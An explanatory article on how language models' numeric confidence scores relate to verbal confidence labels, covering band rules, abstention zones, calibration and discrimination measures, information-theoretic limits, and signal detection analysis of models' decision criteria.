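# Rules that tie a language model's confidence labels to its numeric scores, and the zones in which it must abstain

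## Confidence scores, confidence labels and the rules that join them

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, write wrong answers as fluently as right ones. Developers and researchers therefore often ask a model to state its confidence, to help readers who cannot check an answer judge how far to trust it. The statement can be a number, a word, or a refusal to answer. *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022), an early study, covered the first two forms and gave "61%" and "medium confidence" as examples.

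A model's confidence *score* (the number it states for how likely its answer is to be correct, here from 0 to 100) can disagree with its confidence *label* (the word or phrase it states for its confidence). Suppose someone asks which Athenian reformer set up the Council of 500, and the model replies, "Cleisthenes. Confidence: 90, fairly unsure." The answer is right, but the score indicates high confidence and the label indicates low confidence, so whether a reader repeats the answer or looks it up depends on which one they read. Real models also give scores and labels that disagree. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) asked five small open models for a number under one prompt and a label under another, and found a rank correlation of only 0.13 between the two.

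A *band rule* forbids contradictions between score and label by dividing the scores into bands and assigning one label to each. For example, 80 to 100 might be "high", 60 to 79 "medium", and anything below 60 "unsure". Making every label obey the rule is called *forced consistency*. Developers can use code to replace the model's label with the one assigned to its score, instruct the model in a prompt to follow the rule, or reward it during training for doing so. An *abstention zone* is a band in which the rule also requires the model to decline to answer or say it is unsure.

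The pair "90, fairly unsure" breaks the rule, but the rule doesn't determine whether the score or the label is wrong. Changing the label to "high" or the score to 55 would satisfy it, even though the two changes give the reader opposite advice about the same answer.

### A band rule with ten classes

Researchers at Google DeepMind have used a band rule in a series of experiments on how models form and use confidence. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) showed each model a multiple-choice question and the answer it had given earlier, then asked it to place that answer in one of ten classes, each spanning 0.1 of probability.

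| Band | Label | Band | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0–0.1 | No chance | 0.5–0.6 | Better than even |
| 0.1–0.2 | Really unlikely | 0.6–0.7 | Likely |
| 0.2–0.3 | Chances are slight | 0.7–0.8 | Very good chance |
| 0.3–0.4 | Unlikely | 0.8–0.9 | Highly likely |
| 0.4–0.5 | Less than even | 0.9–1.0 | Almost certain |

The prompt shows the model both columns but asks it to output only the name of a class. The researchers then convert the name to a number by taking the middle of the band, so "Almost certain" becomes 0.95. A reply cannot contradict itself because it contains only a label. Testing whether labels and scores behave alike requires collecting both for the same answers, as Kumaran (2026) later did in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*.

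The scale comes from Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, and *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) includes it among its baseline methods. The lowest class was originally called "Almost no chance" and the next one up "Highly unlikely". Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, wanted each name to begin with a different token (a word or fragment of a word that a model reads and writes as one unit), so that the first token alone would identify the class. "Almost no chance" begins like "Almost certain", so it became "No chance". The bands did not change, so "No chance" now covers answers with up to a one-in-ten chance of being right.

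The bands also differ from ordinary usage in places. The ten-class scale puts "unlikely" between 30% and 40%, but the median person puts it at 20%, according to survey figures reproduced in *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability* (2022).

Neighbouring bands in the rule also share an edge, so a probability of exactly 0.7 is both "Likely" and "Very good chance". This doesn't matter if the model only picks a word and never writes a number. Code that converts numbers to words has to assign each edge to one band, and scores will often fall on an edge if models favour round numbers.

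### Where a score comes from

The simplest way to get a confidence score is to ask the model for one. The DeepMind group also has a prompt for this, in which the model rates its answer with a whole number from 0 (almost no chance of being correct) to 100 (almost certainly correct). Any model that writes text can respond to such a prompt, including commercial models whose inner workings are not public.

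Another source is the arithmetic by which the model writes. At each step a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. *Token-probability confidence* is a number computed from the probabilities of the tokens that make up the answer. If the answer is a single token, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option, that token's probability will do. For longer answers the plain product of the probabilities shrinks with every added token, so Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, take the geometric mean:

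confidence = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

An answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 has a product of 0.36 and a geometric mean of 0.6.

A token score is in one sense more objective than asking the model, since it doesn't rely on the model's description of itself, but it depends on the text before the answer as well as the answer itself. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, took answers from five open models on four datasets and changed only the text before each answer. The average token score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt under which the model had originally written the answer. A band rule applied to these scores would give quite different labels to identical answers.

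The remaining source of scores is agreement between repeated answers. An experimenter asks the model the same question ten times, with some randomness in how it picks its tokens, and counts how many answers have the same meaning. If seven of the ten match, the confidence is 0.7. This takes ten times as much computation as a single answer, and it measures consistency, so a model that makes the same mistake ten times gets a confidence of 1.0.

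Tao and colleagues' survey of methods also lists two related ones. A researcher can train a small classifier (a *probe*) on the model's internal activations, or have a second model read the answer and rate how much its wording hedges. The hedging method is a band rule in reverse, because it turns words into a number. Across 80 models on one hard multiple-choice benchmark, Tao and colleagues found that it generally beat both the stated number and token probabilities. That is some reason not to assume that the number is the model's real estimate and the wording adds nothing.

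A band rule could use any of these sources as its input, and the choice matters because they measure different things. In the four models that Kumaran, Daw and colleagues studied, the stated class correlated with token-probability confidence at between 0.32 and 0.43.

### Measuring confidence on 1,000 answers

An invented model illustrates the measures of how good a set of scores is. It answers 1,000 questions and gives each answer one of three scores. The last column of the table applies the three-label rule from above.

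| Score | Answers | Correct | Wrong | Share correct | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 600 | 480 | 120 | 80% | high |
| 70 | 250 | 150 | 100 | 60% | medium |
| 50 | 150 | 60 | 90 | 40% | unsure |

The model gets 690 answers right, an accuracy of 69%. Its mean confidence is 82%. It is overconfident, as language models commonly are.

*Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct at that confidence. A perfectly calibrated model is right on 70% of the answers to which it gives a 70. The usual summary of how far a model falls short is the *expected calibration error*, or ECE. It sorts answers into bins by score, takes the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers:

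ECE = 0.60 × 0.15 + 0.25 × 0.10 + 0.15 × 0.10 = 0.13

Here the ECE equals the difference between mean confidence and accuracy (0.82 − 0.69) only because the model is overconfident at all three scores. If it had been overconfident at 95 and underconfident at 50, the two errors would have partly cancelled in the difference but added up in the ECE.

*Discrimination* is how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones, regardless of the average confidence level. The standard measure is the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

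The invented model's 690 correct and 310 wrong answers form 213,900 such pairs. The correct answer has the higher score in 104,700 of them, the wrong answer in 31,200, and the remaining 78,000 are ties. Counting each tie as half gives (104,700 + 39,000) / 213,900, or 0.67. Most of the ties, 57,600, pair a correct answer scored 95 with a wrong answer scored 95.

A model's scores can be perfectly calibrated without separating right answers from wrong ones at all. If the model gave every answer a 69, its ECE would be zero and its AUROC 0.5. The score would match its average accuracy but wouldn't help anyone decide which answers to check. If it instead replaced 95, 70 and 50 with 80, 60 and 40, its ECE would again be zero, but its AUROC would still be 0.67 because the answers would keep their order. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues saw the same effect in Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, when they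 mapped each of the ten classes to a success rate estimated on separate questions. The ECE of the stated classes fell from 0.241 to 0.018, but their AUROC stayed at 0.533, barely better than chance.

A low ECE on its own is therefore weak evidence that a model knows when it is wrong. Ghosh and colleagues compared confidence derived from stated labels with agreement among ten sampled answers, on the same 842 questions. The labels had the better ECE, 0.037 against 0.070. To see what this hid, they used the *Brier score*, the average squared distance between confidence and outcome (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one), where lower is better. It splits into parts:

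Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

The calibration term is similar to the ECE but squares the gaps between confidence and success rate. *Resolution* measures how far the success rates at different confidence levels spread around the overall success rate, and uncertainty depends only on that overall rate. For the invented model, the sum is 0.0175 − 0.0219 + 0.2139, or about 0.21. In Ghosh and colleagues' data, agreement had twice the resolution of the labels (0.064 against 0.032) and a better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171). The label-based confidence had a low ECE because it stayed close to the average success rate, like a weather forecaster who gives the historical frequency of rain every morning.

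AUROC can also make a model's confidence scores look better than they are. Yoon and colleagues found that on multiple-choice questions, models that do not reason at length before answering tended to state 95% when the answer they had worked out was among the options. When it was missing, they tended to take the nearest option and state 85%. Both labels were far too high, but they separated right from wrong answers fairly well. On one set of mathematics questions, the model GLM-4 reached an AUROC of 0.681 this way, compared with 0.633 for its reasoning counterpart, although its ECE was nearly twice as large (0.208 against 0.112). Yoon and colleagues regard the AUROC advantage as unearned, and a reader who took the 85% at face value would have been badly misled.

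The last measure, *coverage*, is the share of questions the model answers rather than abstaining. Accuracy figures for a model that abstains mean little without it. If the invented model withholds every answer with a score below 60, its coverage is 85% and its accuracy on the questions it answers rises from 69% to 74%. If it withholds every answer with a score below 80, coverage drops to 60% and accuracy reaches 80%. Compared with answering every question, the stricter policy cuts wrong answers from 310 to 120 but also withholds 210 correct ones.

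Under the three-label rule, all 600 answers with a score of 95 are labelled "high", and no reply can pair a score of 90 with "fairly unsure". What does the reader gain from a rule that "high" must mean 80 or more?

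## The argument that a fixed rule only renames the score

One argument against a fixed rule is that its labels add no information to the scores. If "high" means a score of 80 or more, then "95, high" gives the same information twice. Testing this argument requires separating four properties of a confidence report, because a rule can guarantee one of them without changing the other three.

### Consistent, calibrated, faithful, informative

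A report is *consistent* if its label obeys the band rule. Under the three-label rule, "95, high" is consistent and "95, unsure" is not. Anyone can check this without knowing the question or the right answer.

Checking a model's calibration requires an answer key and many answers. A model that is right on 69% of its answers passes the check if it gives every answer a score of 69.

*Informativeness* is how much a report reduces uncertainty about whether an answer is correct. A constant report of 69 has none. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, imagines a model that is right 80% of the time and reports 95% when it is right and 60% when it is wrong. Its average confidence of 88% is too high, but a reader who learns the pattern can identify every wrong answer.

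*Faithfulness* is agreement between the report and the evidence of the model's own uncertainty. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, take that evidence from repeated sampling. The model's confidence C in a claim is the share of its sampled answers that do not contradict the claim, and the decisiveness D is how certain the wording sounds, also from 0 to 1. For a reply that makes one claim,

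faithfulness = 1 − |D − C|

Suppose a model names the director of an obscure film, and only three of its ten sampled answers agree with that name. Calling the answer certain (D = 1) gives a faithfulness of 0.3, while using a phrase that sounds like a 30% chance raises it to 1. But a faithful label can still mislead the reader, because a model that gives the same wrong name all ten times also scores 1 when it calls that name certain.

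With these definitions, a report can obey the rule and still be dishonest. For example, the model with three matching answers out of ten might report "95, high". Another model might repeat its answer seven times out of ten and report "70, unsure". The rule assigns "medium" to 70, so this pair is inconsistent, but the number matches the model's behaviour, and "unsure" fairly describes an answer it contradicts three times in ten. A program that checked only whether reports obey the rule would accept "95, high" and reject "70, unsure".

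### The argument and its one theorem

The case against the rule has three premises:

1. Under the rule, the label is a function of the score: anyone who knows the score can work out the label.
2. A function of the score carries no more information about correctness than the score does.
3. A report becomes more honest only if it carries more information about correctness or matches the model's real uncertainty more closely.

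It follows that the rule adds no honesty.

Premise 2 is a theorem, the *data processing inequality*. It uses *mutual information*, which measures informativeness in bits. If a share p of the answers is correct, the uncertainty about whether any one of them is correct is

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The starting uncertainty about whether the model is right is 1 bit when p, its probability of being right, is 0.5, and zero when the model is always right or always wrong. The mutual information between confidence and correctness is this starting uncertainty minus the average uncertainty that remains after the reader sees the confidence. Dayan (2023), in *Metacognitive Information Theory*, gives an example from an experiment in which people judged which way a striped patch tilted. One participant was right on 855 of 998 trials, which gives a starting uncertainty of 0.593 bits. The participant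 was right on 415 of 420 trials with high confidence and 440 of 578 with low confidence. The average remaining uncertainty was 0.499 bits, so the confidence reports carried 0.094 bits of information about correctness.

For the invented model, the same calculation gives 0.893 bits of uncertainty before the reader sees the score and 0.822 bits after. Seeing the score therefore reduces the uncertainty by about 0.072 bits per answer, or 8%.

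Xie, in *Lecture 4*, a set of slides on information theory, gives a proof that takes two lines. Applied to a score and a label, it writes the information that the two carry together in two ways, where the vertical bar means "for someone who already knows":

I(correct; score, label) = I(correct; score) + I(correct; label | score)

I(correct; score, label) = I(correct; label) + I(correct; score | label)

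If the score determines the label, the label adds no information once the score is known, so the last term of the upper line is zero. The last term of the lower line cannot be negative. The score therefore carries at least as much information as the label. They carry equal amounts only if the score adds no information once the label is known.

For the invented model, the labels carry the same 0.072 bits as the scores, because its three scores fall in three different bands. A coarser rule, with "high" from 60 upwards and "unsure" below, would give the 95s and the 70s the same label, and its labels would carry only 0.046 bits.

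The theorem limits information but not calibration. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) splits a forecaster's expected loss into parts due to miscalibration, information the score leaves out, and uncertainty that no available evidence could remove. Processing the score afterwards can reduce only the miscalibration.

A band rule can therefore correct calibration without adding information, as it does in the invented model. The model's three scores are all too high, but its success rates of 80%, 60% and 40% fall within the bands for their labels, although "high" only just qualifies. The labels are accurate because they are weaker claims than the scores. For example, "at least 80" is a weaker claim than "95". This is a modest gain in honesty, which premise 3 doesn't account for.

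A label's information depends on the score behind it, and some scores carry very little. In *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026), Claude, Gemini and GPT models marked student work and rated their confidence in each mark. The mean ratings were 60.1 for Claude, 87.9 for Gemini and 76.5 for GPT, with standard deviations of 3 to 5.4 points. The three-label rule would call Gemini's average mark "high" and GPT's "medium", but for both models higher confidence went with slightly larger errors. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a test of six frontier models, similarly found that stated confidence predicted which model had given it far better than it predicted whether the answer was right, so labels computed from such scores would mostly indicate which company's model was in use. Only Claude Fable 5 showed a significant positive correlation between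 confidence and correctness, of 0.12.

### Imposing the rule by code, instruction or training

When code applies the rule, the score alone determines the label. The model has no access to the rule, so the rule cannot change how the model arrives at the score.

Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, found renaming of this sort in software that people already use. The models in that audit return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer, adds a field called "confidence", which a developer might take for a separate estimate. Delaunay showed that Ollama computes it from the probabilities alone:

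confidence = (p_max − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K)

Here p_max is the highest probability and K is the number of options. For a fixed K, the formula only stretches the scale, so it ranks answers exactly as p_max does. An earlier version of Ollama used a formula based on entropy instead. If three options have probabilities of 0.896, 0.061 and 0.043, the entropy formula gives 0.632 and its replacement gives 0.844. A developer who applied the three-label rule to this field would have seen "medium" change to "high" after a software update, even though the model and its answer had not changed.

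Instructing a model to follow a rule is less certain to work than applying the rule in code. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told models the penalty for a wrong answer and instructed them to use their confidence to decide whether to answer or abstain. The instruction changed almost nothing. When the researchers applied the best cut-off to the stated confidence in code, all ten models did better on a very hard benchmark. GPT-5-mini's average normalised payoff at high penalties, for example, rose from −0.54 to −0.09. The code used only the confidence the models had already stated, so it added no information, but it made their decisions agree with that confidence.

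Even a model that follows the rule may not derive its label from its score. If the prompt puts the label first, the model generates a word and then a number that fits it, so a model that would otherwise write "medium, 95" can satisfy the rule by writing "medium, 70". The position of the confidence statement also affects what information it can reflect, as *CALIBER* (2026) points out. Confidence stated before the model reasons can be based only on the question, so it estimates the chance of solving it, while confidence stated afterwards can also draw on the reasoning and the answer.

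With the ten-class prompt from the DeepMind experiments, the model writes no number, so its label cannot be a function of a stated score. Kumaran later collected numbers for the same answers in a separate call, so the number and the class could not influence each other through the text. The wording still linked the two scales slightly, because the numeric prompt defined a confidence of 70 as "moderately confident".

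Some indirect evidence on order comes from Delaunay, who sent models two questions about the same input in one request and compared the answers with those to each question alone. Adding the other question changed 13.1% of Clef-Flash-9B's answers to a true-or-false question when the true-or-false question came second, and 0.9% when it came first. Nimble-9B showed the reverse pattern on a multiple-choice question, with 11.1% of its answers changing when that question came first and 4.0% when it came second. Adding an irrelevant question had almost no effect on either model. The models were answering two questions about a text rather than giving a score and a label for one answer, and they did not write out their answers as a chatbot does. Still, the results make it risky to assume that the later of two reports always adapts to the earlier one.

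The number and the word may instead both come from a common source inside the model. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues found that the internal activations of Google's Gemma next to its answer explain variation in its stated confidence that token probabilities do not. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) summarises the finding as the model computing its confidence while answering, storing it, and retrieving it for output. On that account, the number and the word are both read from a stored estimate, and neither has to be a function of the other.

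If every report obeys the rule, the label is a function of the score in that report, whichever the model settled on first. But the rule only renames the score if the model would have given the same score without it, and only applying the rule in code guarantees that. Instructions and training can change the score itself, and the new score may carry more information about correctness than the old one. The limit is the information about correctness in the model's internal state, which in many small models is a good deal more than they state. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* reports that instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters give near-maximum confidence on over 90% of answers, and that this confidence barely separates right answers from wrong ones. On the same questions, probes of the models' activations reach an AUROC of 0.6 to 0.8.

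Eikema and colleagues used a band rule in training. They sampled ten answers to each question, measured how far the answers agreed, and added a phrase from a table of nine bands, such as "somewhat doubtful" for agreement above 0.3 and up to 0.4. They then trained the model on the result. They call the procedure relabelling, yet it made the model's wording more faithful. Their measure averages faithfulness over levels of confidence, and a score of 0.5 means that the wording is unrelated to the model's confidence. The open model OLMo2 13B scored 0.58 when prompted to express uncertainty and 0.78 after training. Using nine different phrases for the same bands gave 0.80, so the choice of words made little difference. The improvement came from the number behind the words, which measured agreement between samples that someone reading a single answer would not have seen.

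### What forced consistency can erase

A fixed rule can make a model's report worse than the one it would have given freely. The data processing inequality does not exclude this possibility, because it compares a label only with the score that produced it.

Suppose the invented model chooses its own labels for the 600 answers it scores at 95. It labels 450 of them "high" and 150 "medium", and the "high" answers are correct more often. A developer can remove the conflict between "95" and "medium" by changing either the score or the label.

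| Treatment | Report | Answers | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 95, high | 450 | 390 | 87% |
| No rule | 95, medium | 150 | 90 | 60% |
| Change the label | 95, high | 600 | 480 | 80% |
| Change the score | 95, high | 450 | 390 | 87% |
| Change the score | 70, medium | 150 | 90 | 60% |

The 150 answers labelled "medium" are a quarter of the group but contain 60 of its 120 errors. A reader with time to check 150 answers would check those and find all 60. Once code has changed every label to "high", the reader must pick 150 at random and will find 30 errors on average.

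The loss in bits is the uncertainty in the merged group minus the average uncertainty in its two parts:

h(0.80) − [0.75 × h(0.867) + 0.25 × h(0.60)] = 0.722 − 0.668 = 0.054

This quantity is I(correct; label | score), the term that was zero in the proof because the score fixed the label. A free label can make it larger than zero. If the free labels add nothing at the other two scores, the score and label together carry 0.104 bits per answer across all 1,000 answers. Forced consistency makes the reports look tidier but cuts this to 0.072 bits, a loss of nearly a third.

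If a model assigned the free labels "high" and "medium" at random, it would be right on about 80% of each, and merging the two groups would lose no information about correctness. In real data, the success rates of random labels will rarely match exactly, and small chance differences make the estimated information too large. Cacioli corrects for this by shuffling confidence against correctness 2,000 times and subtracting the information still measured after shuffling.

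Changing the score to 70 satisfies the same rule and keeps all the information. The 150 answers join the 250 that already had a score of 70, which are also right 60% of the time. The expected calibration error also falls, from 0.13 to 0.09. So the loss comes from always changing the label to match the number when the two conflict. A developer who writes code to do that has assumed that the number is more reliable than the label.

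A word the model chooses freely may carry information that its score does not. In the marking study, a single value accounted for 39% to 56% of each model's confidence ratings, so a word could have separated many answers that shared a score. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) found that, in situations that called for uncertainty, a model wrongly expressed certainty 14% of the time in words and 80% of the time in numbers. Basing the words on those numbers would make the words less reliable. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) suggests that words and numbers differ less. It asked three reasoning models for confidence from 0 to 9, from 1 to 100, or as "low", "medium" or "high", and compared how each format ranked the phrases that introduce a proposed answer. The rankings were almost the same, with an average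 correlation of at least 0.932 in every model. But a ranking of phrases can hide the kind of disagreement about single answers that Ghosh and colleagues found. None of these figures shows whether the word is right when it differs from the number.

### The model's real uncertainty, and the reader's

Premise 3 assumes that the model has a single real uncertainty. *Not One Belief* (2026) gives a reason to doubt this. In one condition of a two-turn experiment with the open model Qwen2.5-7B, the likelihood of the answer rose on 172 of 200 questions while the stated confidence did not rise, and on 51 of those the stated confidence fell. A report that matched the likelihood more closely would have matched the stated confidence less closely. Forced consistency makes two of the model's statements agree, but a researcher would still have to decide which measure of its uncertainty they should match.

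The premise also leaves out the reader, who can use a fixed rule to detect mislabelling even though the rule does not prevent it. Without a rule, "high" has no fixed meaning, so no record of results could prove it wrong. Under the rule, "high" means at least 80% correct, and anyone with an answer key can check that by counting. The invented model got 480 of its 600 "high" answers right, which is exactly 80%, so one more error would have put it below the minimum.

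A reader who also sees the number gains little from this, since "95" was already a claim that someone could check, and the invented model fails that check. The gain goes to people who see only the word, for instance in a product that hides the score. The data processing inequality compares the rule's label with the score, which is the wrong comparison for these readers because they had only the free label before the rule. If the free labels were noise at every score, the rule raises the information these readers get from zero to 0.072 bits per answer. If the model instead labelled the 95s as in the table and followed the rule elsewhere, its free labels gave them 0.104 bits, and the rule reduces that.

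## Signal detection theory: moving the line without seeing better

If a model gives the label "high" to too many wrong answers, a developer can raise the minimum score for that label. Fewer answers then get the label, and a larger share of those that do are right, but the model is no better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint signals, measures an observer's *sensitivity* and *criterion* separately. Sensitivity is how well the observer can tell two kinds of case apart. The criterion is how much evidence the observer needs before giving a particular response.

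### Two distributions and a line

Signal detection theory assumes that each case produces evidence that can be expressed as a single number. Here the cases are a model's answers, and the evidence is whatever signal makes the model more or less confident in them. Correct answers tend to produce more evidence than wrong ones, but the two groups overlap. In the simplest version, the evidence in each group follows a bell curve of the same width.

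Suppose the wrong answers centre on 0 and the correct ones on 1, each with a standard deviation of 1. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres in standard deviations, so here it is 1. The model calls an answer "high" if its evidence lies above some line. The *hit rate* H is the share of correct answers above the line, and the *false-alarm rate* FA is the share of wrong answers above it. A researcher can't see the curves but can count hits and false alarms, and work back from those:

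d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −(z(H) + z(FA)) / 2

The function z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve. For example, z(0.69) is 0.5 and z(0.31) is −0.5. The criterion c is the signed distance of the line from the midpoint between the two curves. When c is positive, the model uses the label "high" less often than it would with the line at the midpoint, and when c is negative, it uses it more often.

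If this model answers 1,000 questions and gets 690 right, moving the line from 0.5 to 1.5 has the following effect.

| Line for "high" | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | "High" answers | Share correct | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 69% | 31% | 573 | 83% | 1 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 31% | 7% | 234 | 91% | 1 | 1 |

The stricter line raises accuracy among the answers labeled "high" from 83% to 91%, but the model is no better at judging itself, because d′ is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 with the first line and −0.5 + 1.5 = 1 with the second. The stricter line removes the label from 75 wrong answers and 264 correct ones.

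The earlier invented model, which gives scores of 95, 70 and 50, behaves in much the same way. Widening "high" from scores of 95 to include scores of 70 moves c from −0.11 to −0.96, while d′ barely changes, from 0.80 to 0.81.

A band rule sets criteria in this way, although it states them as scores. If the model with a d′ of 1 is calibrated, its score is the probability of being correct given the evidence x, and

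score / (100 − score) = (0.69 / 0.31) × e^(x − 0.5)

Evidence of 0.5 then gives a score of 69, and evidence of 1.5 gives 86. The two rows of the table are two versions of a band rule, one with "high" starting at 69 and the other at 86. A rule with more labels has more lines on the same axis. The three-label rule, with edges at scores of 60 and 80, has lines at evidence values of 0.11 and 1.09. Cacioli (2026) points out in *LLMs as Signal Detectors* that an abstention threshold is also a criterion.

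Overconfidence changes the criterion a rule sets. If the model states 86 when its evidence is only 0.5, a rule that starts "high" at 86 will let through all 573 answers in the first row, and 83% of them will be right. The same rule could set quite different criteria for two models.

"High" answers are also less reliable when the questions are harder. Suppose the line stays at 1.5 and d′ stays at 1, but the model gets only 400 of 1,000 questions right. "High" answers are then correct 75% of the time instead of 91%. A calibrated model would give lower scores on the harder set, which would raise the line because an answer would need stronger evidence to be labeled "high". If a model always turned the same evidence into the same score, the line would stay at 1.5.

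Something similar happens with people. Tekin, Lin and Roediger (2018), in *The relationship between confidence and accuracy*, showed participants two short videos of a laptop theft and asked them to pick the thief from six photographs. Highly confident identifications were 94% accurate on the easier line-up (d′ = 1.98) and 87% accurate on the harder one (d′ = 0.88). Some participants rated their confidence using words alone, and others used words with numbers attached, such as "3-very sure". Adding the numbers did not change accuracy at any level of confidence. This is weak evidence about band rules, because a 3 on a four-point list is only a position and not a probability.

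### Moving the line in real models

Unlike a band rule applied in code, a new prompt or further training can change a model's sensitivity as well as its criterion, so researchers have to measure the two separately.

*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows how a single accuracy figure can hide the difference between sensitivity and criterion. On a benchmark that tests when a model should call a software tool, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64. Gemma rarely called the tool, even when it should have, while Phi called it on most examples, including many where it shouldn't have. They were about equally good at telling apart the examples that needed the tool and those that didn't, so Gemma needed a more lenient criterion and Phi a stricter one.

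Criteria from different benchmarks are hard to compare, because each benchmark has its own mix of examples and no common zero. Dong and colleagues therefore built a test called FLIPACT, in which a formula computes how strong the case for an action is. One question describes a very dry room and asks whether using a humidifier is wise. If v is how far the room is from normal, the evidence is the amount by which the tool brings it closer:

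evidence = |v| − |v after using the tool|

The humidifier scores +2 in the very dry room and −2 in a dangerously wet one, and the right answer is "Yes" whenever the evidence is above zero. Both questions draw on the same knowledge about humidifiers, so a model must take the state of the room into account to get both right. Dong and colleagues then fitted a curve to how often each model answered "Yes" at each level of evidence. The slope of the curve measures sensitivity, and the point where the curve crosses one half measures the criterion.

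They tested 44 open models on 1,880 such questions. Sensitivity generally rose with size within a family, for example from 0.34 in the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 to 0.58 in the 32-billion one. The criterion did not depend on size in the same way. Two releases of Mistral-Small, both with 24 billion parameters, had criteria of +2.18 and −1.10, so the first was biased against approving actions and the second towards it. Of the 21 models whose criterion could be determined with their reasoning mode off, 18 were biased against approval.

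Dong and colleagues then tried to move only the criterion. One method was *steering*, which adds a fixed direction to the model's internal activations while it writes. On the tool-calling benchmark, steering raised the share of examples on which the older Mistral-Small called the tool from 37% to 55%. Its c fell from 0.39 to −0.13, and its accuracy fell by three points. The other was *distillation*, which here means training a model to reproduce the answers of its own steered copy, so that the shift remains without steering. For comparison, they trained the same models on the correct answers.

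| Model | Sensitivity before | After distillation | After correct answers | Criterion before | After distillation | After correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.47 | 0.55 | 1.09 | +2.33 | −2.11 | −0.02 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.75 | 0.73 | 1.22 | +1.88 | +0.86 | +0.18 |
| gemma-3-12b | 0.36 | 0.35 | 1.56 | +2.17 | +0.30 | −0.41 |
| Mistral-24B | 0.59 | 0.42 | 1.16 | above +3 | +0.19 | +0.08 |

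Distillation moved all four models' criteria towards acting, while no model's sensitivity changed significantly. Accuracy on unseen questions rose by one to five points, because all four had initially acted too rarely. Training on correct answers raised accuracy by 17 to 24 points, but the gain in sensitivity did not carry over to other benchmarks. The shift in criterion carried over to all six benchmarks that Dong and colleagues tried, raising accuracy where a model had acted too rarely and generally lowering it or leaving it unchanged where the model had already acted too often.

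These results show that the line can be moved without changing what a model can tell apart, but not that every attempt will succeed. Dong and colleagues chose steering strengths that kept sensitivity close to its original value, so it stayed stable partly because of that choice. A further test ruled out a change in sensitivity of more than 0.12 for Qwen3.5-9B and gemma-3-12b, but was inconclusive for the other two models. FLIPACT concerns decisions to act, so applying it to confidence labels is an analogy.

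When Dong and colleagues reworded the questions so that "No" meant acting, they found that the apparent reluctance to act of three Qwen3.5 models and GLM-4-32B came mostly from a preference for the word "No". Similarly, a model that rarely uses the label "unsure" might have a low line for confidence, or it might favour other words. Applying a band rule in code would remove a preference among words but not any preference among numbers.

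Prompts can also move the line, at least in larger models. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 tasks with two possible answers, such as deciding whether a sentence is positive or negative. When the prompt described one answer as risky, the models generally required more evidence before giving it. GPT-5's criterion was below −0.6 when one answer was risky and above 0.6 when the other was. Sensitivity also changed significantly in 4 of 27 comparisons, in one case by 41%.

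Cacioli had less success with small models on factual questions. A prompt asking for caution hardly moved the criterion of Llama-3-8B-Instruct or Mistral-7B-Instruct, but it made them refuse about a tenth of the questions, and their sensitivity fell by 0.11 to 0.25. The program that marked the answers missed many correct ones, so the exact figures are doubtful, but they suggest that an instruction to be careful can leave a model worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

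Cacioli also tested *temperature*, the setting that controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words. Raising the temperature changes the model's answers, so it isn't a pure criterion control, even though it changes only how probabilities become choices and leaves the underlying calculation alone. As temperature rose from 0.1 to 2.0, the accuracy of Llama-3-8B-Base on trivia questions fell from 59% to 34%, while the AUROC of its token-probability confidence rose from 0.75 to 0.86. The AUROC rose without any gain in the model's knowledge, because the extra mistakes were easier to spot.

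### What a band edge does to clustered scores

Moving the line along a model's stated scores doesn't produce the gradual effect that the bell curves suggest, because models use only a few of the available numbers. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to state their confidence from 0 to 100 on general knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions. Each model's three most common values made up between 78.2% and 92.1% of its replies. No model used more than 28 of the 101 possible values, and multiples of five accounted for at least 88% of every model's replies.

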